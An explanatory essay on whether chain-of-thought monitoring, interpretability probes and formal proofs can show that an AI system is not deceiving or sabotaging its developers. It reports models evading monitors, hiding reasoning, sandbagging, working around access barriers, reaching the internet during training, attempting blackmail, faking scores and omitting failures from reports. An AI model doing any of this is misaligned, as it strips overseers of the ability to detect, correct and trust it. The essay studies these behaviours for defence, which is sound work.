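OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, tested whether models can follow instructions about how to reason in writing, such as answering a genetics question without the word "chromosome". A model that cannot do this on request probably can't disguise its reasoning either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote "Oops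 I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had reduced this kind of control more than tenfold, so more training seemed to make models easier to trust.

Six months later the trend had reversed. On chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In Astra, unlike earlier models, control increased during reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released the model, it was still investigating why. It was fairly confident that graders had not put significant direct pressure on the text, and quite confident that a design change was not the cause. The March finding supported what the first section calls a bare extrapolation, which failed within one generation of models.

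A model's control over its written reasoning is only a proxy for how well that reasoning can be monitored. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depends on the instruction and the test. Inc. Russia reports that in a later OpenAI study, models with more control were not always better at avoiding detection. It adds that the ability to change the text does not prove an intention to deceive.

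Monitorability also fell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to the system card, this is mostly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on three sets of tests but remained on two others. In one of these, on health questions, the planted influence changed Astra's answers while its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent reason, much as in the hint experiments of 2023.

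AISI also used competition mathematics problems to measure how much less Astra depends on written reasoning than Sol does. When the models wrote nothing down, Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra had the same rate on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it considered the model better behaved than Sol. Part of the evidence came from a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, which reveals less in Astra than in Sol. If this method was a little under half as likely to catch misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol, the two models could have behaved equally badly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation,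 because Astra also did better on tests of what models do. After meeting a barrier such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Still, a developer cannot use the chain of thought to show that a model has improved without first checking that it is as informative as before.

Later results from OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) attributes models' ability to reason without text to better prediction of ordinary writing and some design changes. It attributes their greater control over their written reasoning to reinforcement learning and training on other models' output. It calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent.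 OpenAI has also reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer models more often omit known obstacles when they report on their work, which is close to the fault the company fears.

It is uncertain whether a monitor should read a model's chain of thought. Exame describes a simulation in which AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the records, and 51 per cent when it also received the full chain of thought. It may have accepted the other model's justifications, or two models from one family may share blind spots, a risk that AISI raises. AISI could not distinguish between these explanations by trying another developer's model, because OpenAI had temporarily required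 it to process the full text only with OpenAI's models. The system card does not explain the result or give the number of records, and the result conflicts with the tests in which the text helped, but it is still a reason not to assume that more text always makes a better monitor.

Monitoring has still caught real problems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which simple detectors scan a model's internal activity, other models examine its reasoning and tool use, and further models investigate anything suspicious. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in, and the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached the company's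 systems. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert because OpenAI expanded the system after the break-in and knew what the system had to catch. It is also unclear how much the chain of thought contributed in either case.

In December, AISI summarised its own and others' tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and found that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

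### What a clean transcript is worth

Suppose 2 per cent of the company's transcripts contain a serious violation, and a monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If the monitor misses 19 per cent of violations, the chance that an unflagged transcript contains one is about 0.4 per cent. If it misses 51 per cent, the chance is about 1.1 per cent, and the company has learned little by reading. More reading does not help if the monitor misses the same kind of violation every time.

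So the value of the written reasoning depends on the harm. Deleting a database or copying the AI's own weights to an outside server is visible in the AI's actions, and OpenAI found that a monitor doesn't need the chain of thought for many severe harms of this kind. Leaving an experiment out of a report takes no extra thought, so the company should look for omissions by comparing the report with the log. The written reasoning is most valuable for detecting long schemes whose individual steps look innocent, such as steering months of research away from a flaw in the successor.

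When a model does poor research, the company can't tell from its actions alone whether it is sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) or doing its best, so reading its reasoning would be especially useful. But deciding to give a worse answer may take very little thought, so the written reasoning may not show it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

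Even for long schemes, the justification lasts only while the model needs the written reasoning and people can read it. The company should therefore repeat both measurements for every new model, and decide beforehand which results would make it stop relying on the method. OpenAI has similarly committed not to accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour generalises. It has promised to give details later.

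The company should stop relying on the text at once if a model completes a task that it cannot do without writing and a competent monitor finds no trace of the work in what it wrote. OpenAI has not seen this in Astra. The other warning sign is a gradual rise in what the model can do without writing, because the company can trust the text only about schemes much harder than that. Between Sol and Astra, the limit on mathematics problems rose by a factor of 8.6. Two more increases of that size would take it from half an hour to about 38 hours. This extrapolates from only two models and one kind of problem, but 38 hours is roughly a working week, as long as the longest tasks on which the company has checked its system.

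## Can inspecting a model's internals replace observing its behaviour?

A model that reasons without writing does so in its internal computations, and developers can record every number it computes. Interpretability is the study of these computations. If the company could read its AI's motives from them, it would not need to stage an opportunity for sabotage to learn whether the AI would take it. Similarly, someone who understands how Volkswagen's defeat device works can predict what the engine will do on the road without driving the car.

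Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside a model could help prevent misuse. Developers now learn that a trick gets round a model's refusals only when somebody tries it. If they could inspect the model's internals, they might block all such tricks systematically. Other researchers extend the argument to deception, because a model skilled at deception can say whatever people want to hear but would probably find it much harder to fake the computations behind its words.

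### Fitting a probe

The simplest tool for this is a *linear probe*, a formula that estimates one property of a text from the model's *activations*. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for each token. To build a probe for lying, researchers label texts by whether the model is lying or honest in them and record the activations at one layer. They then look for a direction in which the activations of the two groups differ.

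Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the honest texts averaged (1, 2) and the lies (3, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, −1). The probe therefore doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which gives 0 for the average honest text and 5 for the average lie. A new text with activations (2.5, 1.2) scores 3.8, so it looks more like a lie. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and researchers often fit the direction by logistic regression:

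P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of multipliers, and w·x is the sum of each activation times its multiplier. A computer searches for the w and b that make the labels most probable. Researchers then choose a threshold, often one that gives the probe a fixed share of false alarms on ordinary honest text.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI, trained probes on answers to instructions that asked for either honesty or deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a 2026 paper on probes for truth, reports that Apollo's probes transferred well to strategic deception outside their training examples, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random lie above a random honest answer) of 0.96 to 0.999.

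A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims on records of AI agents at work, where it reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the records that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, reading their records. The probe therefore picked up signs of falsification that a reader could find in the records, and the result is no evidence that it could detect a Gemini model's intention if the record showed no sign of it.

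False alarms matter more when deception is rare. Suppose the probe's rates at the 1 per cent setting also held for single actions, and the company's AI took a million actions, of which 1,000 were deceptive. The probe would catch 189 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real.

### Lies of a new kind

Probes trained to detect deception can do much worse on examples unlike those in training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes, and three scored 1.000 on examples like those in training. The best scored 0.722 on two other sets combined. Each pair of training examples had identical answers, and only the instructions made one honest and the other deceptive. Four probes scored above 0.95 on a new set built this way, but none scored above 0.706 on role-play in which the deception was in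 the answers. Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on the same role-play, perhaps because it used a larger model.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* compares two probes that were both perfect on fresh examples of a model cooperating. On the same deceptive trials, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080, which means the second ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The company could not have told them apart by testing them on a cooperative model. One likely reason is that a cooperative model gives the answer it takes to be true, so a probe can learn to read either "this is true" or "this is what I will say". Probes trained on both cooperative and deceptive examples reached 1.000 in the same paper, so the activations did contain the information.

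Wider training also helped in other experiments. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes which failed when the style of the text changed recovered almost completely, to between 0.979 and 0.983, after training on varied styles. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved the AUROC by only 0.032 with a single general-purpose probe, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight would have improved it by 0.108. They recommend that developers decide which type of deception they fear and build a probe for it.

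The company could follow this advice by training a probe on unreported failures from its own week-long tasks. But each of these repairs required somebody to know how the new cases differed from the old ones.

### Features and circuits

A probe answers only the question its builders thought to ask. A more ambitious approach tries to list everything that the activations represent. Models seem to represent far more concepts than a layer has numbers, so the concepts have to share numbers, which researchers call *superposition*. They look for *features*, directions that each stand for one concept, and describe an activation x as a sum of a few of them:

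x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is present, usually zero. A small separate network called a *sparse autoencoder* learns the features from a large collection of recorded activations. Its training penalises two things, the error in the sum and the total size of the a's:

penalty = ‖x − Σ aᵢfᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The number λ sets how much the total size of the strengths counts. The total matters because different sums of features can give the same activation. If (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) are all features, the activation (1.4, 1.4) could be 1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) or 2 × (0.7, 0.7). The strengths total 2.8 in the first sum and 2 in the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single feature. Researchers chose to favour smaller totals, and the model may not divide up its concepts the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic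 Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the theoretical foundations of such methods are weak.

A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections through which they affect one another and the output. Researchers test a proposed circuit by changing one part and seeing how the rest changes. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match.

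These swaps are better evidence for a bridging premise than a high score on a test set. If several computations use the same pattern, a computation nobody has examined is more likely to use it too.

### Words the model does not write

The patterns in those experiments came from a method that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. The researchers calculate how a tiny change at layer ℓ would alter the final layer, and average the result over positions in a thousand prompts:

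J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

h stands for the activations at each layer. The averaging separates the words the model is generally ready to produce from those an activation leads to in one particular text. Multiplying an activation by J, then applying the step that normally turns the last layer into words, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this the *J-lens*.

The J-lens could let people read some of the reasoning that is too short to need a chain of thought. When researchers removed the patterns it detects, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Complicated unwritten reasoning therefore seems to pass through patterns that people can read. But this is a finding about particular models, not a consequence of their design like the limit on how many layers a calculation can run through.

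The method also allowed an experiment that behavioural testing could not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, which by the rule of three would limit the rate to about 1.7 per cent. But the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words in the activations, the share of runs in which the model said that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. With the words suppressed, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent) and still refused on ethical grounds in most of the others. The suppression may have disturbed more than the model's recognition of the test, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the 1.7 per cent limit holds outside testing.

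Anthropic has also examined the internals of its commercial models, for example to estimate how often Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on transcripts from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a flaw in a program and decided to invent one. The J-lens showed "panic" where the model made that decision and "fake" as it began to write that it would add the flaw. In another, the model edited a file to improve a score, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false numbers. In both cases, the misconduct was also visible in what the model wrote or did. These cases suggest that the J-lens can help explain misconduct that auditors have found, but they are weaker evidence that it would find misconduct auditors had missed.

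### Finding an objective that someone planted

Researchers can test whether a method finds hidden problems by planting one themselves. For an *auditing game* in 2025, Anthropic taught a model that the automated graders used in training had certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and trained it to cater to those biases without disclosing this. Four teams of auditors then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Some could examine its internals, while others could only talk to it. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

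Gurnee and colleagues later tried the J-lens on the same model. Even when the prompt was a simple multiplication, the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the answer. They never ranked that high in a comparison model without the objective. The researchers also gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its answers, the lens often showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which were almost absent in an ordinary model.

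These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what had gone into each model and therefore which words to count. In the model that cheated, the suspicious words were already common after it had read invented documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating, so the J-lens may partly have picked up the subject of those documents. An objective that arose by accident in training might have no such words associated with it. In the company's AI, a tendency to avoid experiments that expose flaws in the successor might show up only as the words "efficient" or "promising".

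Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every harmful computation passes through the patterns they can read. In one experiment, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those patterns. Claude then said the language was French but, when asked to continue the passage, wrote fluent Spanish. Claude is so practised at writing Spanish that it doesn't use those patterns to do it. The same might be true of a well-practised habit of leaving out failed experiments.

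### What counts as a known case of deception?

Researchers use planted objectives as a substitute for natural deception, which they can rarely identify with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this difficulty is the main obstacle to testing any detector. They want to detect *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden misleads its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical would provide more evidence. Similarly, a model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

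Researchers often get models to lie by putting them in a story. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini assures him that there has not, and describes its own posture and gaze as it does so. The test counts this as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines is not lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often named AI safety researchers. Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true. After Gemini read that it was the Chinese model Qwen, it maintained this so firmly that Smith and colleagues think it was better described as mistaken than as lying.

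A model's chain of thought can provide clearer labels for training a probe, because models sometimes write that they intend to deceive. But any deception the model doesn't mention there is labelled honest. A probe trained on these labels might detect only the deception that a reader of the text would have caught.

The company can test a probe on week-long tasks by comparing reports with the log. To use the probe in the months-long programme, the company also needs the premise that deception there will produce the same internal signal. Greenblatt calls for this kind of bridging premise in the Redwood Research essay. To check it directly, the company would need a confirmed case of deception from the programme, which it hoped to do without.

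Evidence about mechanisms, such as the swap experiments, can support the premise without such a case. So can a record of how well probes transfer. The company could build probes on its three previous models, predict how well each would work on the next model and on longer tasks, and then check the predictions. The months-long programme would still be longer than any task in that record.

### An alarm and a silence

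Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its AI is deceptive, and its detector would flag a deceptive AI 60 per cent of the time and an honest one 2 per cent of the time. If the detector raises an alarm, the chance of deception rises to 88 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. If the detector would flag only a tenth of AIs that deceive in the way this one might, the chance after no alarm is still about 19 per cent. How much the lack of an alarm should reassure the company therefore depends on the detection rate. That rate is in doubt because known cases of deception are hard to find, whereas the company can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary honest work.

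Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that it is not. He thinks that people who believe it is are right about the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. Superposition makes internals hard to read, and the best tools make errors. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but to rule deception out they would have to know that they had not missed any. By high reliability he means roughly 99.9 per cent, and he doubts that any current approach can reach it for systems far more intelligent than people. In the comments, he adds that he would be shocked if probes allowed more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar cases in a new generation of models.

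Nanda is less sure about the distant future, since large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not. He still wants developers to use interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours, which interviews researchers on its podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. His team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work that it can test on present ones (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

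*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* still supports using interpretability, mainly because its errors may differ from those of other methods. A second detector helps most when it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. One commenter gives a reason to expect different errors. Behavioural methods, such as writing the first words of a model's answer for it, worked well on the model in Anthropic's auditing game, but perhaps only because nobody had put much effort into making that model's words look good. Companies do so for their products, so a commercial model's internals may reveal more than its text.

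The company can easily lose this independence. If it labels the probe's training examples by reading chains of thought, the probe may miss the same things the reader misses. If it trains the AI until the probe stops raising alarms, the AI may learn to deceive without triggering the probe. The company should therefore keep at least one internal detector out of the AI's training and label that detector's examples from the log.

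### What a complete explanation would add

Developers have all of their model's weights, which describe it completely, but nobody can work out from those billions of numbers what the model will do five months into deployment. A complete explanation would have to account for everything the model computes, in terms that let people work out how it will behave.

An explanation that covers almost all of a model's behaviour can still miss a mechanism that matters. Suppose the features that researchers have identified reproduce 99.9 per cent of a model's behaviour on ordinary text. Leaving out a mechanism that acts on one input in a million would hardly change that figure.

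One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another replies that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model it addresses. Another objection is that the explained part may well be unsafe, because the exact strength of a feature can carry information that its name does not reveal, and many rules that make sense individually may do something unexpected together.

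With a complete explanation of how its AI works, the company could look for conditions under which the AI would conceal a failed experiment, including conditions it could never create in a test. Finding one would show that the AI can't be trusted to report every failure. To show that there are none, the company would have to reason about every possible input, as mathematicians do when they prove a theorem about a program.

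## Can the safety of an AI system be proved mathematically?

A program that doubles whole numbers always produces an even number. Testing a billion inputs would not prove this, but algebra does, because 2n is divisible by 2 for every whole number n. *Formal verification* applies this kind of reasoning to larger programs. Engineers specify mathematically what a program may do, then prove that no input can make it do anything else.

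### What the proof of seL4 covers

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much work such a proof can take. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified seL4, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it. The project took about 25 person-years, including designing the kernel and inventing new tools.

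In 2009, the group finished proving that the C code implements a mathematical specification of the kernel. The code does only what the specification permits, whatever requests other programs make and in whatever order. The group later extended the proof to security properties and to the machine instructions the computer runs.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof leaves out. It takes for granted a few hundred lines of low-level code, the code that starts the kernel, and the handling of some fast memory inside the processor. It also assumes that the hardware behaves as the mathematical model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. The original proof relied on the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, but a tool now checks the compiler's output automatically. Engineers could in theory verify the remaining code as well.

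A mathematical proof cannot establish how hardware will behave, because a claim about a physical object needs evidence from observation. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in the next row. The proof is still valid in such a case, but the chip does not behave like the model used in the proof.

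Verified software has nevertheless done well in practice. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, that built verified flight-control software for several vehicles, including a helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it. The company's logging program could be smaller than seL4, so verifying it is a realistic aim. But the company also wants to know whether the AI's work will do harm, and that depends on the world outside the computer.

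### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof to such questions through an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then shows that the AI's behaviour meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that the behaviour violates it.

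Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a painkiller once an hour. The AI looks at the patient's pulse, breathing and complaints, and proposes a dose. Nobody understands how it decides. Between the AI and the pump sits a simple gate that can reduce the dose. The three parts might be:

- World model: in each hour the patient's body removes at least 20 per cent of the drug in it, and the pump then adds the new dose.
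- Safety specification: the body never contains more than 10 mg of the drug.
- Verifier: a proof that the specification holds for every possible sequence of proposals if the gate never lets more than 2 mg through.

The proof is short. If the body contains x mg and the gate lets through u mg, then an hour later:

new amount ≤ 0.8x + u

If x is at most 10 and u is at most 2, the new amount is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2, which is 10. So a patient who starts within the limit is still within it after one hour, and by the same reasoning after every later hour that the pump runs. The proof uses no fact about the AI, so it holds even if the AI is confused or trying to poison the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a strength of their approach, since it can give a guarantee for a system that no one can interpret.

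The arithmetic is a priori even in the strict philosophical sense. But we know only from observation that the body removes at least 20 per cent of the drug an hour, and this may be false for some patients. If a patient with failing kidneys removed only 10 per cent, hourly doses of 2 mg would take the amount in the body past 10 mg at the seventh dose, and eventually close to 20 mg. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to this patient because its assumption about the rate of removal would not hold.

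The claim about the world model is therefore the bridging premise. A manufacturer can support such a claim by measuring how quickly many patients, including those with poor kidney function, clear the drug from their bodies, but the company has no comparable population of research programmes to measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for uncertainty about the model. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then:

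P(specification holds in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With a one-in-a-million chance of error per hour, the pump has at least a 99.93 per cent chance of meeting its specification for a 30-day month. For a research programme with a million steps, the same error rate per step guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance. The formula's ε must also hold whatever the AI chooses to do. If a scheming AI knows where the world model is wrong, it can steer towards those situations, so an error rate that the company measured in ordinary use would be far too low.

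A world model is unnecessary if the specification covers only a program's inputs and outputs. "The gate never releases more than 2 mg" and the specification for seL4 are both of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees about outcomes, such as the amount of drug in a patient's body. Those guarantees require a model of whatever lies between the output and the outcome.

### Why proofs might be worth the trouble

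Theory has made other engineered systems safer. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but after engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. Those engineers also had many collapsed bridges to learn from, so the comparison supports adding theory to experience but doesn't show how well theory works without it.

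A better argument for using proofs with AI is that people can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. Finding a proof may take a mathematician years, but a computer can check each step against fixed rules. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. The company could therefore accept a proof from an AI it suspects of scheming. If the checker is sound, the AI cannot get a false theorem past it by being persuasive. The company lacks this protection with a debater or an adviser, because someone still has to judge what they say.

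AI could also remove the main practical obstacle, which is the labour. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports a 2025 benchmark in which models had to write a program for each of more than 12,000 specifications and prove it correct. Commercially available models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean, and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. Ammann directed a funding programme for such work when she wrote the paper, but others can check the zlib theorem themselves.

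The zlib result also shows that proofs are easiest to use when the specification is short and exact. Its specification fits in one sentence, and "the original file" has an exact meaning. In the benchmark, too, the models received the specification and had to supply the rest. As AIs write more of the proofs, the specification becomes the place where a mistake or a trick can go undetected. For instance, the checker would accept a proof that the company's log contains every experiment sent through the official channel, even if the AI had left a second channel open.

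ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, argues that proofs are also useful in training AI. A program may pass its tests by cheating, but a proof has to cover every case. Developers who reward proofs are therefore much less likely to reward cheating, as long as the specification is right.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, have a more ambitious plan to build systems up from simple parts, such as sensors, memory and processors. Each part would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Larger systems would inherit guarantees from their parts. Early products might include chips that work only in a permitted place or stop after a set time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that it should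 be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The most common objection is about the world model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to start from. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and nobody could collect enough to support strong guarantees about an AI acting in the real world. Dickson adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades, and is puzzled that advocates of proof have mostly dismissed them.

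A DNA synthesiser can refuse every sequence on a list, but to prove that it never makes anything dangerous, someone would have to specify in advance which molecules harm people. Biologists don't know enough about the human body to do this. They don't know what all human DNA does, and they recently found an unfamiliar kind of RNA in the gut whose function is unknown. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some proposals for proving safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

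Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For things as complicated as people, it can include a range of possible behaviour, and the proof must then hold for the whole range. The pump's model already does this by using "at least 20 per cent" instead of an exact figure.

But widening the range reduces what anyone can prove. If the manufacturer allows for patients who remove only 1 per cent of the drug an hour, the largest constant dose that keeps the amount below 10 mg is 0.1 mg, too little to help most patients. For a research programme that could affect the whole world, a range wide enough to be safe might rule out every useful action.

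Their second reply is that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. So if such AIs are possible, such models are too. This is a good answer to the objection that the world is too chaotic to predict, but it gives less reason to think that safety can be proved. Verification is harder than attack because an attacker needs to predict the consequences of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the AI might try. The attacker's model may also be inside a neural network that nobody can interpret.

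The third reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Norton's account of induction supports this, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and a formal proof may lead people to trust it more than they should.

Some errors in a model also show up before they cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations disagree with the model. A blood test after the third dose could reveal, four hours before the amount of the drug passed the limit, that the patient's kidneys were removing it too slowly. The company could require a new proof for each week of its programme. This would protect it from gradual drift, but not from an error that first appears in an irreversible step.

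### What counts as harm?

The pump's specification uses a 10 mg limit as a stand-in for harm, but a patient who has also taken sleeping pills may be in danger at 6 mg. The specification also permits the pump to give no drug at all and leave the patient in pain.

The gap is wider for larger tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a measurable quantity that usually accompanies harm, but by Goodhart's law, a capable AI may satisfy the measure and still do damage. If they learn the specification from people's choices, even unlimited data usually fits several accounts of what people want.

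Several methods partly address the difficulty of writing a formal safety specification. Engineers can specify the behaviour of a whole car rather than its camera system, because it is much easier to say that the car must not hit anything than to define what it means for the cameras to identify an object correctly. Developers can also demand more than safety requires, for instance that an AI have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. AI systems could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict, which people could then judge. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches face the same difficulty, because they also have to state formally what an AI should aim for.

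That last point is fair, but it doesn't help the company. A specification for its programme would have to define what it means for a more capable successor to stay under human control, and the company is running the programme partly to find that out. It can specify narrower things that would limit the damage, such as which computers the AI can reach and which actions need a person's approval.

### Proving things about very large networks

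A proof about a language model's own behaviour would also have to account for the model's size. Many neural networks contain units that are either on or off, depending on the input, and the network follows a different formula for each combination. With only 100 such units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Good methods rule out many combinations at once, but language models have vastly more units. There is also no simple statement of what a language model should do.

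The pump avoids the problem because the proof is about the gate. Dalrymple and colleagues think this is often easier, because the rules of a domain tend to be simpler than the skill of acting well in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, whereas nobody can write down everything a strong chess program has learned. So people may be able to check a move without understanding how the program chose it. This works if the rules determine whether the output is safe, as the arithmetic does for the pump, but there are no such rules for a new idea in alignment research.

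A second option is to have an AI produce a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. In the pump's case, the certificate is the statement "the amount is at most 10 mg". Someone had to think of that statement, but proving that each step preserves it then took only one line. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for the British programme of that name, describes how a second neural network can learn a certificate when a system, such as a network that controls a power grid, is too complicated for people to find one. A small, trusted program then checks the certificate.

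Tegmark would replace the network with ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic method worked out the network's algorithm and rewrote it as code, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The company needs this kind of step from test domain to target domain. But Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition has a perfect specification. Nobody knows whether a language model's skill at research can be expressed as an algorithm short enough to write out as readable code.

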